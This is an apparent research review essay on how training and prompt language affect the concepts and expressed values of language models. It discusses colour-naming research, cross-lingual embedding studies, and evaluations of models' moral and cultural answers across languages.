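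The languages in a model's training text might shape its concepts permanently, or a multilingual model's concepts might shift with the language of the prompt. Language could also matter more for models than for people. A person can see the difference between two blues whatever her language calls them, but a model trained only on text learns about colour entirely from words. Text still carries some information about differences that a language doesn't name, since people whose language has one word for green and blue presumably write different things about leaves and the sky.

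### Colour terms

Colour is the best-studied case because researchers can show everyone the same samples. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay published a comparison of 20 languages. Speakers first listed their basic colour terms, the smallest set of simple words that could name any colour. Then, on a chart of 329 coloured chips, they marked every chip that each term covered and the best examples of it.

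Berlin and Kay concluded that all languages draw on the same eleven colour categories and acquire them in a partly fixed order. In their original sequence, a language with two colour words has one for white, red and yellow and another for black, green and blue. A language with three has a separate word for white. A language with five also has separate words for red, yellow and black, but still has one word for both green and blue. Languages then gain separate words for green and blue, then a word for brown, and finally words for purple, pink, orange and grey.

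Anthropologists objected that 20 languages were too few, that Berlin and Kay had sometimes questioned only one speaker of a language, and that all the speakers also knew English. The World Color Survey, begun in 1976, was designed to answer these objections. Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey* describes how fieldworkers showed 330 color chips, one at a time, to an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages. Some of these languages have as many basic color terms as English. Kay and Maffi's *Number of Basic Colour Categories*, for example, lists eleven for Yakan, a language of the Philippines.

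Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, used the survey to test whether languages agree more than they would by chance. They found the centre of each colour category in each language and measured how closely the centres clustered. Then they rotated each language's whole pattern of names around the colour circle by a random amount, which kept the pattern's shape but moved its categories to other hues. They did this 1,000 times, and the real centres clustered more tightly than the rotated ones every time.

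Later analyses found that the best examples of colour categories agreed across languages even more closely than the categories' centres did. Languages with fewer colour terms than English have fewer boundaries between colours, but tend to put those boundaries in the same places. According to Kay and Cook, a few languages break the general pattern. One study also found that speakers of the same language differed much more in their choices of the best red or green than languages differed in their average choices.

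Two languages can agree on the best example of a colour and still differ on which other shades the word covers. Suppose a language has one word for green and blue, and its speakers choose a typical green as the best example. They would agree perfectly with English speakers on a test that used only typical greens, but not on one that included the sky, which English speakers call blue. They can still describe the sky's colour with a phrase, so translation is possible without a separate word for blue.

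Value words might work like colour words, with speakers of two languages agreeing on flagrant disrespect but not on milder cases. But the comparison is limited, because much of the regularity in colour naming probably comes from people everywhere having similar eyes. One computer model reproduced many of the survey's patterns just by grouping colours so that those within each category looked as similar as possible. Researchers also have no equivalent of the colour chart for respect or privacy.

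### Do translations mean the same thing?

Outside colour, researchers have to compare meanings through how people use words. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) does this for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using word vectors trained separately on each language's Wikipedia. Its results are therefore also evidence about simple monolingual models.

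For the English word "beautiful", the method works as follows:

1. Find its 100 nearest neighbours among the English words in the study, and note how similar each one is to it.
2. Translate the neighbours into French, and note how similar each translation is to "beau".
3. Correlate the two lists of similarities.
4. Repeat the procedure from French to English, and average the two correlations.

The three closest neighbours of "beautiful" were "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities between 0.51 and 0.55. Their French translations were less similar to "beau", at 0.20 to 0.32, which lowers the score. To find a realistic upper limit, Thompson and colleagues compared English vectors from two different collections of text. The average score was only 0.53, so a score of 0.4 between two languages is fairly high.

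Words for numbers, time and close relatives agreed best across languages, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32 and "water" 0.28, while "feather" and "branch" scored 0.12. Words for things people can touch scored no higher than abstract words. Thompson and colleagues think words for numbers and relatives score well because they form tightly organised systems. The words for five and ten have the same relation to each other in any language that counts in tens, and a few distinctions, such as sex and generation, organise the words for close family.

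Low scores do not necessarily mean that people have different concepts. In the comparison between the two English collections, "rustle" scored zero, though English speakers presumably agree about what it means. The scores do contain some information about meaning, but they correlated at only 0.33 with bilinguals' ratings of how similar Dutch and English translations were.

Thompson and colleagues' best evidence for real differences is that languages of more culturally similar societies scored as more similar in word meaning, even after controlling for shared history and geographic distance. They measured cultural similarity using 92 non-linguistic traits, such as how people get their food and organise marriage. Random noise would not produce that pattern, but differences in subject matter might, because herding and fishing societies would write different things about animals even if they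 agreed on what counts as an animal.

*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) reached a different conclusion about concrete words, finding that their meanings varied less across languages than those of abstract words. Meanings also varied less within a topic than between topics. The study analysed Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and English-test essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. The essays suggest that people carry some of their first language's associations into English, although learners' mistakes could produce a similar pattern.

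Emotion words are closer to values. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues compared them in 2,474 languages by looking at colexification, the use of one word for two related concepts. If the languages of one family often use the same word for grief and regret, while those of another use the same word for grief and anxiety, then grief is closer in meaning to regret in the first family and to anxiety in the second. They built a network of these links for each language family. The networks differed considerably, though families from nearby regions had more similar ones. But every family distinguished emotions mainly by how pleasant they are and how much they arouse the body.

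Colexification shows which senses a word has but not how often people use each one. Thompson and colleagues found that, for their 1,010 meanings, a measure based on colexification predicted bilinguals' ratings much less well than word vectors did. In their data, cultural similarity predicted agreement on words for food, animals and parts of the body, but not on emotion words. Emotion words evidently vary, but the two studies seem to differ on what the variation correlates with.

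### Adding a second language to English

All these comparisons mix differences between languages with differences in what people write about, and comparisons of existing models also mix in differences in size and design. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) controlled for more of these differences by training 40 small models themselves. They tested whether adding a second language changed a model's English concepts. All the models had 310 million parameters and the same design and vocabulary. Some were trained only on English, and others on English and one other language: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

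Mukherjee and colleagues compared an English-only model with a bilingual one by aligning their representation spaces with a Procrustes rotation, fitted on 3,000 common English words. They then tested the alignment on 1,000 other English concepts from subjects such as values, family, religion, food, clothing and law. They located each concept along 50 contrasts, such as individualism–collectivism, sacred–secular and white–red. Each contrast is the direction from one word's vector to the other's in a model's representation space. A wedding dress, for example, might be closer to white in one model and to red in another.

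For contrast *i*, the disagreement between models *a* and *b* is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{w} \big| p_i^a(w) - p_i^b(w) \big|$$

where the sum runs over the 1,000 concepts and $p_i^a(w)$ is the position of concept *w* along the contrast in model *a*. That position is the inner product of the concept's vector, after the rotation, with a vector of length 1 along the model's own direction for the contrast. If "wedding dress" is at 3 on the red–white line in one model and at 1 in the other, it contributes a disagreement of 2.

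Two English-only models also disagree if they start from different random weights. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore subtracted the average disagreement between such models, so that only the excess counts:

$$\Delta D = D(\text{English-only}, \text{bilingual}) - \bar{D}(\text{English-only}, \text{English-only})$$

A bilingual model trained for as long as an English-only one gets less English, so it has to train longer to get the same amount. The researchers compared the models both at equal training length and with equal amounts of English, once with the same English documents for both models and once with different ones. The table gives the median excess across the eight languages.

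| What the two models had in common | English-only model | Bilingual model | Disagreement between English-only models | Median excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English, same documents | 1,500 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 2.26 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English, different documents | 1,500 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| Total training, same documents | 3,000 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 3.20 | 0.53 |
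| Total training, different documents | 3,000 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 3.20 | 0.32 |

The average excess was above zero in all 32 comparisons, and the same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language. The excess appeared by the first checkpoint, after 500 steps, and remained when a more flexible map was used instead of a rotation. It was close to zero in the vectors the models look up for each token and largest, on average, in the middle layers. Multilingual models also seem to share most between languages in those layers, so it makes sense that a second language would affect English most there.

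The effect is small, however. Depending on the comparison, the second language added 7% to 17% to the disagreement that different random starting weights produce on their own. That baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only three pairs of English-only models at each training length. If those pairs happened to be unusually alike, all 32 comparisons would overstate the effect. Each bilingual model was also trained from only one random start.

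Longer training may explain part of the excess in the first two rows, where the bilingual model had trained for twice as long as its partner. Disagreement between English-only models grew from 2.26 to 3.20 as they trained for longer. In the last two rows, the bilingual model was trained on only half as much English as its partner. Comparing an English-only model after 1,500 steps with another after 3,000 would show how much disagreement arises without a second language.

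The result for physical words also limits what the experiment can show about culture. Mukherjee and colleagues tested 100 common physical words, including parts of the body, which they expected to be less affected. In the comparisons with shared documents, these words had a higher mean excess than the 1,000 main concepts (0.483 compared with 0.386). As Mukherjee and colleagues also conclude, a second language seems to disturb English representations generally, rather than specifically those of concepts on which cultures differ.

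It is also unclear whether language itself causes the disturbance. The training text came from sources such as children's books, conversations with children and film subtitles, in proportions that varied by language. A model trained on more subtitles in one language and more encyclopaedia articles in another could form different associations for that reason alone.

### Associations and boundaries

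Even a large shift along one of these contrasts would not show that a model had a different concept. If "wedding dress" moves towards red, the model associates wedding dresses more strongly with red things, as one might expect if its training text described Chinese weddings. It could still apply the term to the same garments. Similarly, two people can agree on which colour chips are blue even if only one of them associates blue with sadness.

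Suppose the value word "privacy" is closer to "individualism" in an English-only model and closer to "collectivism" in a model that also learned Indonesian. The second model might associate privacy more with families and villages than with individuals, so it might treat a neighbour who reads a family's letters as wronging the whole household. But both models could still classify reading the letters, and not reading a public notice, as an invasion of privacy. To test whether the boundary of the concept differs between the models, a researcher would have to ask about cases between these two and see where each model's answer changes.

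The measure is also ambiguous because each model's own word vectors define the direction of each contrast. If the vectors for "individualism" and "collectivism" move when a model learns Indonesian, "privacy" can change position on the line between them without changing its relation to any other word. Averaging over 50 contrasts makes it less likely that one odd pair of words explains the whole result, but it doesn't make a single shift easier to interpret.

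Associations might still affect which examples a model gives, which considerations it raises first, or how it continues a story about a wedding. Mukherjee and colleagues measured only internal states, so it remains unknown whether the shifts they found change what a model writes.

### Which words agree best in a translation model

Mukherjee's models each learned at most two languages. In *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, Mathewson (2026) studied 135 languages in one model, a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, which Meta trained to translate among 200 languages. He used 101 concepts from the Swadesh list, a set of basic words that linguists use to compare languages. He put each word into the English sentence "I saw a ___ near the river", took its vector, and removed the features that nearly all the vectors shared. He then scored each concept by the average cosine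 similarity between its vectors over all pairs of languages.

| Kind of word | Average agreement across languages |
|---|---|
| People | 0.77 |
| Nature | 0.72 |
| Animals | 0.60 |
| Properties | 0.57 |
| Parts of the body | 0.55 |
| Actions | 0.54 |
| Pronouns and pointing words | 0.45 |

The highest-scoring words were concrete nouns, but concreteness doesn't guarantee a high score. Body parts scored about the same as actions, and "louse" had the lowest score, 0.12. Mathewson attributes some of the low scores to words that are rare in the training text, and others to ambiguous English words in the list. "Bark", for example, can mean the bark of a tree or of a dog, so translations in different languages may have used different senses.

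Mathewson explains the low scores for pronouns and pointing words by the different distinctions that languages make. Tamil, for example, has two words for "we", and neither exactly matches the English word. Other languages mark the listener's status or distinguish more degrees of distance than "this" and "that". The test sentence probably lowered these scores too, because "I saw a we near the river" is ungrammatical. But the ranking of concepts was similar when Mathewson gave the model each word by itself, so the sentence cannot be the main reason.

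He also divided each vector into parts:

$$e_{c,\ell} = \bar{e} + \mu_c + \lambda_\ell + \varepsilon_{c,\ell}$$

Here $\bar{e}$ is the average of all the vectors, $\mu_c$ is what a concept has in common across languages, and $\lambda_\ell$ is what a language adds to all its words. The remainder, $\varepsilon_{c,\ell}$, is specific to one concept in one language. Anything peculiar to the Tamil "we" would appear in this remainder, which the averaging experiments on concepts in multilingual models largely cancel out.

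When the model received single words, the shared concept accounted for 45% of the variation, the language for 26% and the remainder for 30%. In the English sentence, the language's share fell to 4%, but the remainder barely changed, at 32%. Some of the remainder must be noise, but Mathewson argues that it also has structure, because a language that shifts "man" in some direction tends to shift "woman" in a similar one, while unrelated words shift independently. This pattern could reflect a difference in meaning, but related words might also shift together because they have similar endings or the same grammatical role.

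NLLB-200 also reproduced some regularities of human languages. The main direction of variation among its eleven colour words put them almost exactly in Berlin and Kay's order, from black and white to purple, pink and orange (a rank correlation of 0.93). The order held after correcting for word length, but the early terms are probably also more common, which might produce a similar ranking. Concepts that share a word in at least three language families also had closer vectors, even in languages that use a different word for each. Those meanings may be close for everyone, or training on some languages may affect how the model represents others.

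Meta trained NLLB-200 on translations, which directly pushes the model to give "dog" and "chien" similar vectors. High agreement between languages in this model is therefore weak evidence that they would also agree in a model trained on ordinary text. The low scores may be more informative, because they persisted despite that training. But languages with less training text were also further from the others on average, so some of the disagreement may come from poor learning rather than differences in meaning.

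### How strong alignment can hide local disagreement

These findings are compatible with the strong alignment between separate monolingual models, because a rotation between two models can fit well on average even if a few concepts don't match at all.

Suppose an English and a Tamil model each have vectors of length 1 for the same 1,000 concepts. After the best rotation of one set onto the other, 980 of them match perfectly, and the other 20 are perpendicular to their counterparts, so their cosine similarity is zero. The average similarity is 0.98. The squared error is 2 for each mismatched concept, or 40 in total, which is 4% of the total squared length of the target vectors. By either measure the models look almost identical. But if the 20 mismatched concepts are "privacy", "respect", "honour" and other value words, the models don't match on any of the words that matter for a value specification.

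Real differences are likely to be less extreme and more spread out. In Mukherjee's experiment, for instance, the rotation fitted the 3,000 alignment words well, but the other 1,000 concepts still differed. Some differences may also be in how topics relate to each other. If Lewis et al. are right that meanings vary more between topics than within them, two models could relate "theft" to "fraud" in the same way but differ in how they relate either to family loyalty. Matching sentences to their translations would rarely reveal such a difference.

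A better test would report how much the models differ on each concept separately and compare that difference with two baselines. One is how much models trained on the same language disagree about that concept, which Mukherjee and colleagues measured only for English as a whole. The other is how much speakers of that language disagree, as the World Color Survey recorded for colour. If an English and a Tamil model differ on "respect" no more than two English models do, we can infer little about the languages from the difference. If they differ more, and in the same borderline cases as Tamil and English speakers, the models have probably inherited the difference from the people who wrote their training text.

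## Does a model express different values when asked in a different language?

A model's internal associations can shift without changing what it writes. Researchers test whether expressed values also differ by asking one multilingual model the same question in two languages and comparing the answers.

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, tested GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, in English and Chinese. They used tasks that psychologists developed to compare cultures, and collected 100 answers per measure in each language. Some tasks measure social orientation, which is interdependent if someone puts relationships and the group first, and independent if they put personal goals first. Others measure cognitive style. A holistic thinker explains events by their context, while an analytic thinker explains them by the properties of the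 people or objects involved.

When prompted in Chinese, both models gave answers that psychologists associate with more interdependent or holistic thinking than in English. To show how close a person is to relatives or colleagues, they chose pairs of circles that overlapped more. They were more likely to reject an argument that is valid but has an absurd conclusion: everything made of plants is healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy. They also blamed people's behaviour more on the situation, and gave higher odds that two fighting kindergarteners would one day become lovers. Language also affected advice. When choosing a slogan for an insurance company, GPT leaned towards one about the customer's family in Chinese and one about the customer's own peace of mind in English.

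Zhang and Lu call the effects "medium to large" by the standards of behavioural science, as Dolan (2026) reports in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*. Psychologists developed those standards for studies of people, though. A common measure of effect size, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual answers:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{Chinese}} - \bar{x}_{\text{English}}}{s}$$

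In a study of people, *s* reflects how much people differ from one another. When one model answers the same question 100 times, *s* reflects only how much its answers vary from run to run, which may be very little. A small difference can then produce a moderate *d*. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a study of attitudes to mental health, ChatGPT-4o rated a character's depression at an average of 68.2 in English and 66.7 in Chinese, with a spread of about 4. The difference is only 1.5 points, but *d* is about 0.4 in size, close to the 0.5 that psychologists call medium.

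### The dispute over cultural tendencies

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, argue that the results depend on the particular models and tasks. They object that Lu and colleagues tested only two models, used 4 to 12 questions per task and did not publish the questions. They also object that scales designed for people assume a self that a language model lacks. They wrote 30 to 60 questions for each of four tests and gave them to eight newer models, four American and four Chinese. In the table, a positive *d* means higher ratings in Chinese.

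| Test | Questions per language | Overall *d* | Models with a significant difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people and relationships change | 60 | 0.05 | DeepSeek (0.20), Qwen (0.14) |
| Causes of behaviour | 30 | 0.02 | Qwen (0.54), GPT (−0.19), ERNIE (−0.17) |
| Validity of arguments | 30 | 0.00 | None |
| How a relationship will develop | 30 | 0.00 | GPT (0.21), Kimi (−0.24) |

Most differences were tiny. In the test on whether people change, adding the statement that people often change moved the ratings about 30 times as far as switching languages did. When Sun and Wang repeated the task with overlapping circles, only ERNIE answered differently in the two languages.

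Averages across models understate the effect of language, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. On the causes of behaviour, Qwen's ratings on a seven-point scale were 0.57 points higher in Chinese and GPT's were 0.18 points lower, but the average difference across all eight models was 0.02. *OptimismBench* (2026), which tests forecasting rather than values, also found that the effects of language largely cancelled out across 17 models.

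Sun and Wang's experiments also differ from the original ones in ways that could have hidden the effect. In their sample prompt, they told the models to rely only on the scenario and not to assume details such as cultural background. In the test on the causes of behaviour, they told the models in both languages to answer as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction was enough to make English answers resemble Chinese ones, which suggests that this test would show little difference between the languages. Sun and Wang also present the test on whether people change as a substitute for the original collectivism scales, which ask about loyalty to the group.

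Their results show that the effect is easy to remove, but do not show that Lu and colleagues were wrong about GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the original study, declined to publish the criticism, saying it did not fundamentally challenge the study's conclusions. Lu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, though Zhang and Lu told Dolan that readers should be cautious about applying their findings to other models or versions.

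### Moral dilemmas in six languages

If a model prompted in Hindi took on the values of Hindi speakers, its moral judgments should agree with theirs about as well as its English judgments agree with those of English speakers. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 publicly downloadable models, with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, on moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Some of the dilemmas were translated from English or Chinese. Others came from UniMoral, a collection that includes judgments from speakers of each of the six languages.

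UniMoral compares models' answers to dilemmas with those of people who judged them in the same language, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Because the people and the models worked in the same language, neither translation nor an English answer key can explain the gap. On dilemmas from a Chinese benchmark with Chinese annotators, the models also scored slightly higher in English than in Chinese, although they scored highest in Russian, at 0.51.

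These are weighted F1 scores, which combine how often a model is right when it gives an answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. If a question has two equally common answers, a model that always gives the same one scores 0.33. The Hindi result therefore looks more like a failure to do the task than a distinct set of values. Disagreement among the Hindi speakers could also have lowered the score.

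Farid and colleagues also tested whether the models' choices on UniMoral followed the moral concerns of the people who had judged the dilemmas. They looked for links with five concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) in each of the six languages. Only four of the 30 links tested were statistically significant, and one or two would be expected by chance. The link with fairness was negative in English and positive in Spanish. No concern predicted the models' choices in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

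The models' written reasoning varied less than their verdicts. Qwen-3.5-27B, the best of the 13 models, reasoned mainly from consequences in every language except Hindi, where it reasoned mainly from duty. Its Chinese answers did not clearly emphasize harmony or the group, which is hard to reconcile with what Lu and colleagues found, unless the effect depends on the task or the model. A language model classified the reasoning, and an expert checked its classifications for only 40 answers.

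### Newer models

*Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a small test from 2026, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each company to score topics from 0 to 100 by "how important and positive they are for society". Each model did this 20 times in each of four languages. Arabic prompts generally produced lower scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores for religion, Islam and Christianity. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality were fairly stable. The average standard deviation across languages was 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Claude Opus 4.6.

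The author acknowledges that a few topics in four languages can show only a general trend, and that a single number leaves out most of a judgment. The question also combines importance with approval. A model could consider abortion an important issue without approving of it, and a translation could easily emphasize one more than the other. Not every language made the answers more conservative, since both larger models gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese.

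Votes are cruder than scores but easier to interpret. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares how eight models voted on Swiss ballot proposals in the country's four national languages.

| Model | Lowest share of yes votes | Highest share of yes votes | Proposals with the same vote in all four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% (Italian and Romansh) | 48% (German and French) | 97.9% |
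| Claude | 46% (French) | 50% (German and Italian) | 93.8% |
| Qwen | 45% (German) | 52% (French) | 83.3% |
| Grok | 6% (German) | 17% (French) | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek | 54% (German) | 60% (French) | 81.2% |
| Command A | 40% (Italian) | 54% (Romansh) | 77.1% |
| Llama | 54% (French) | 94% (Italian) | 58.3% |
| Mistral | 17% (German) | 82% (Romansh) | 50.0% |

Only Llama and Mistral had statistically significant differences between languages. Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so its 82% in Romansh is based on about 28 answers. That figure would fall to about 48% if refusals counted as votes against. GPT-5.4's votes could stay stable while its scores shifted because a six-point shift on a 100-point scale changes a yes-or-no answer only if the model was nearly undecided to begin with.

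Other recent tests also find shifts between languages, but these tend to leave the broad pattern intact. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models the same choices between two defensible actions in English and Russian. The shifts were larger than sampling noise, but the models kept largely the same order. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which tested 14 languages, changing the language often moved models by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass, but a model told to answer as a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to that corner than to the opposite one. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), which uses dilemmas about Chinese social values, found that responses to the same dilemma differed across six languages and that preferences also depended on the model.

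### How much answers vary within one language

A difference between a model's answers in two languages is weak evidence that it expresses different values if its answers vary just as much within one language. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between people's answers in different countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

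Khan and colleagues also rewrote job application letters to express contrasting cultural values and had models choose between the letters. Of all the changes they made to this task, asking for reasons before the rating had the largest effect on some values. Sun and Wang asked for reasons and Lu and colleagues did not, which might account for part of their disagreement. The answer options matter too. GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries above lives in others when it had to pick a side, but when it could answer "no preference", it did so every time.

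Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared this kind of instability with the differences between models. They gave 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, and repeated each question with different random seeds and with 30 versions of the instructions. For model *m* and question *q*, their noise-to-signal ratio is

$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{models}}(q)}$$

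where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the spread of a model's answers to an identical prompt, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is their spread across the 30 versions, and $\sigma_{\text{models}}$ is the spread between the average answers of different models. If these are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so the noise is larger than the signal.

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 model–question pairs, with a median of 0.87 and a maximum of 5.56. Changing the tone of the instructions to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of the world's values, comparable to the distance between countries.

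Adding the two kinds of noise together is a deliberately strict choice. If they are independent, they are usually combined as the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example, this gives 0.67 and a ratio of 0.84, so some of the 49 pairs would probably pass a milder test. Nguyen and Ahmad used only English prompts, and their signal is the difference between models, not between languages. But any translation is also a rewording, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer in 25 of 29 English rewordings of the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable. The 2026 test of translated topics used only one wording per language, so its lower Arabic scores for homosexuality need checking against other wordings.

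The way a model chooses each word can change the conclusion about its values. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared models' answers with those of people in the World Values Survey. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and sampled its words at random, its mean squared difference from American respondents was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When it always chose the most likely next word, the difference rose to 0.188, more than twice the 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the most different pair of countries in the comparison.

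### Telling a shift from noise

When a model answers a question differently in two languages, the cause could be noise, a change in the question's meaning in translation, the model's guess about who is asking, or a difference in values. To rule out noise, a researcher needs to test several wordings in each language. Suppose a model rates the importance of privacy at 60, 66, 70, 74 and 80 in five English wordings, and at 52, 58, 62, 66 and 72 in five Thai ones. The averages are 70 and 62. With only one wording in each language, the researcher could have found the English rating up to 28 points higher or the Thai rating up to 12 points higher.

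Asking more questions also helps, but repeating the same few soon stops helping. Asking each of four questions a hundred times gives precise averages for those four but doesn't show how the model would answer a fifth. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), the results of Lu and colleagues held across different measures and prompt formats, so they pass part of this test. Sun and Wang's larger sets of questions still leave doubt about how far the pattern extends.

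Much of the inconsistency in the table of Swiss votes could come from randomness, so a comparison between languages needs a baseline. A model that randomly gave the opposite of its usual answer 10% of the time, whatever the language, would vote the same way in all four languages only 66% of the time ($0.9^4 + 0.1^4$). But the Llama and Mistral shifts are evidently more than noise, because random slips would affect every language alike. Llama voted yes on 94% of the proposals in Italian and 54% in French.

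### Checking the translation

The standard way to check that a translated question has kept its meaning is back-translation, in which someone who has not seen the original translates the question back into its first language. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compares how seven models rate people and AI systems on qualities such as creativity and emotional perceptiveness. The models rated people as more perceptive than AI in English, but showed no such difference in Chinese. However, the back-translation showed that the Chinese phrase emphasised being considerate rather than sensing others' emotions, so the models may have been answering a different question. The models also favoured people less strongly in Chinese when they rated intrinsic worth. That wording passed the check, so this difference still holds, although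 it was only just statistically significant.

Researchers could also ask the model the back-translated question in English. If the English answer shifts to match the Chinese one, the wording caused the difference. If the English answer doesn't change, something else about Chinese caused it.

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, found another way to separate the question from the answer. They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 from a Chinese benchmark. Nine models judged each dilemma in English and in Chinese, and reasoned about each version in both languages. If $Y(s,t)$ is the percentage of narrators that a model condemns when the story is in language *s* and the reasoning in language *t*, the effect of the reasoning language is

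$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(|Y(E,C) - Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) - Y(C,E)|\Big)$$

where *E* is English and *C* is Chinese. The effect of the story's language is the same calculation with the roles reversed. Suppose a model condemns 40% of narrators when everything is in English, 33% when only the reasoning is in Chinese, 37% when only the story is, and 30% when both are. The reasoning language then has an effect of 7 points and the story language an effect of 3.

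The actual averages were close to this example, at 7.2 and 3.5 points. If the translated stories had caused the whole shift, the verdicts would have followed the language of the story. A different translation program produced a similar ratio, so the quirks of one translator don't explain the result either. The formula ignores the direction of each change, so noise raises both figures, but noise alone would not make one twice the other.

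### Guessing who is asking

A question in Chinese strongly suggests that the user is Chinese, and a model might adapt its answer to that, as it might for a user who wrote in English and mentioned living in Shanghai. To test for this, a researcher could ask the same question in both languages, with some prompts stating that the user is a nurse from Chicago and others that she is a nurse from Shanghai. If the English and Chinese answers no longer differ once the prompt states the user's background, the original difference came from the model's inferences about that background. If the answers still differ for the same nurse, the language itself has an effect.

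Lu and colleagues came close to this test when they told the models, in English, "You are an average person born and living in China." The answers moved towards the Chinese pattern. This shows that a cultural role is enough to produce the shift, but the shift may have another cause when someone simply writes in Chinese. The prompt also gives the role to the model, whereas the explanation concerns the user.

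The mental-health study gives some evidence against the guess. It varied both the language of the prompt and whether the people in the story were native Chinese speakers living in China or native English speakers living in the United States. ChatGPT-4o rated depression slightly lower when the prompt was in Chinese, but higher when the people were Chinese. If the language acted only as a hint that the people involved were Chinese, both changes should have moved the rating in the same direction. Language had a much larger effect on whether the model would recommend a therapist (81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese), while the people's background had no significant effect. This evidence is only indirect, because describing the people in the story may not change what the model infers about the user.

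*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), which covers interpersonal advice in 12 languages, likewise finds that telling a model to play a native speaker has a different effect from having it write in that speaker's language. The two are easy to confuse in practice. To make models reason in Chinese, Li and colleagues used prompts such as one that called the model a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese. Some of their 7.2 points may therefore come from the role rather than the language.

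### What a different value would look like

A shift that survives rewording, retranslation and a description of the user could still be a general change in how strict or agreeable the model is. In Li and colleagues' study, most models were more lenient in Chinese. To find out whether their priorities changed as well, Li and colleagues scored each dilemma on concerns such as care, equality and loyalty, and fitted the equation

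$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_{d} \beta_d\, x_d$$

where *P* is the probability that the model condemns the narrator, $x_d$ is the dilemma's score on concern *d*, and $\beta_d$ is the weight that the concern carries in the verdict. If only $\beta_0$ differs between languages, the model is more lenient about everything. If the weights change their order, it has different priorities.

In one of their examples, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. In Chinese, the model may be more lenient, or it may give more weight to loyalty than to equality. A single verdict fits both explanations, so researchers could use a set of dilemmas in which loyalty and equality conflict to different degrees to distinguish them. They would also have to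 check that the model counts the same acts as disloyal in both languages.

If a model's values differ between languages, the difference should also affect what it does in other settings. Survey answers are a poor guide to this. On the STONIC benchmark, cited by Didenko and colleagues, models' answers to a values questionnaire had almost no correlation (0.04) with the values in their free-text responses to situations. Lu and colleagues' slogan experiment is useful because it found the same difference in a practical recommendation as on the questionnaire scales. This suggests that the effect in GPT-4 is more than a quirk of one questionnaire, though no test has yet shown that it persists when the user's background is held constant.

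The leniency that Li and colleagues found has stronger support, since it appeared across many models and nearly 1,900 dilemmas and remained after the translation check. The models' moral verdicts change, so this is a difference in expressed values in the broad sense, but their priorities may not differ. Evidence that models adopt the values of a language's speakers is much weaker. Farid and colleagues tested this directly by comparing models' choices with native speakers' judgments. Agreement was lowest in Hindi and Arabic, and the speakers' moral concerns predicted almost nothing about the models' choices.

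## What decides a model's values: prompt language, training text or maker?

If a model's answers in Hindi don't reflect the values of Hindi speakers, something else must shape them. That may be the company's post-training or the text the model was trained on. The prompt language may matter mostly because it determines which part of that text the model relies on. To separate these influences, researchers have compared models from different makers in several languages, and one team has also trained a model on new text to see what changed.

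### Do models from different makers have the same preferences?

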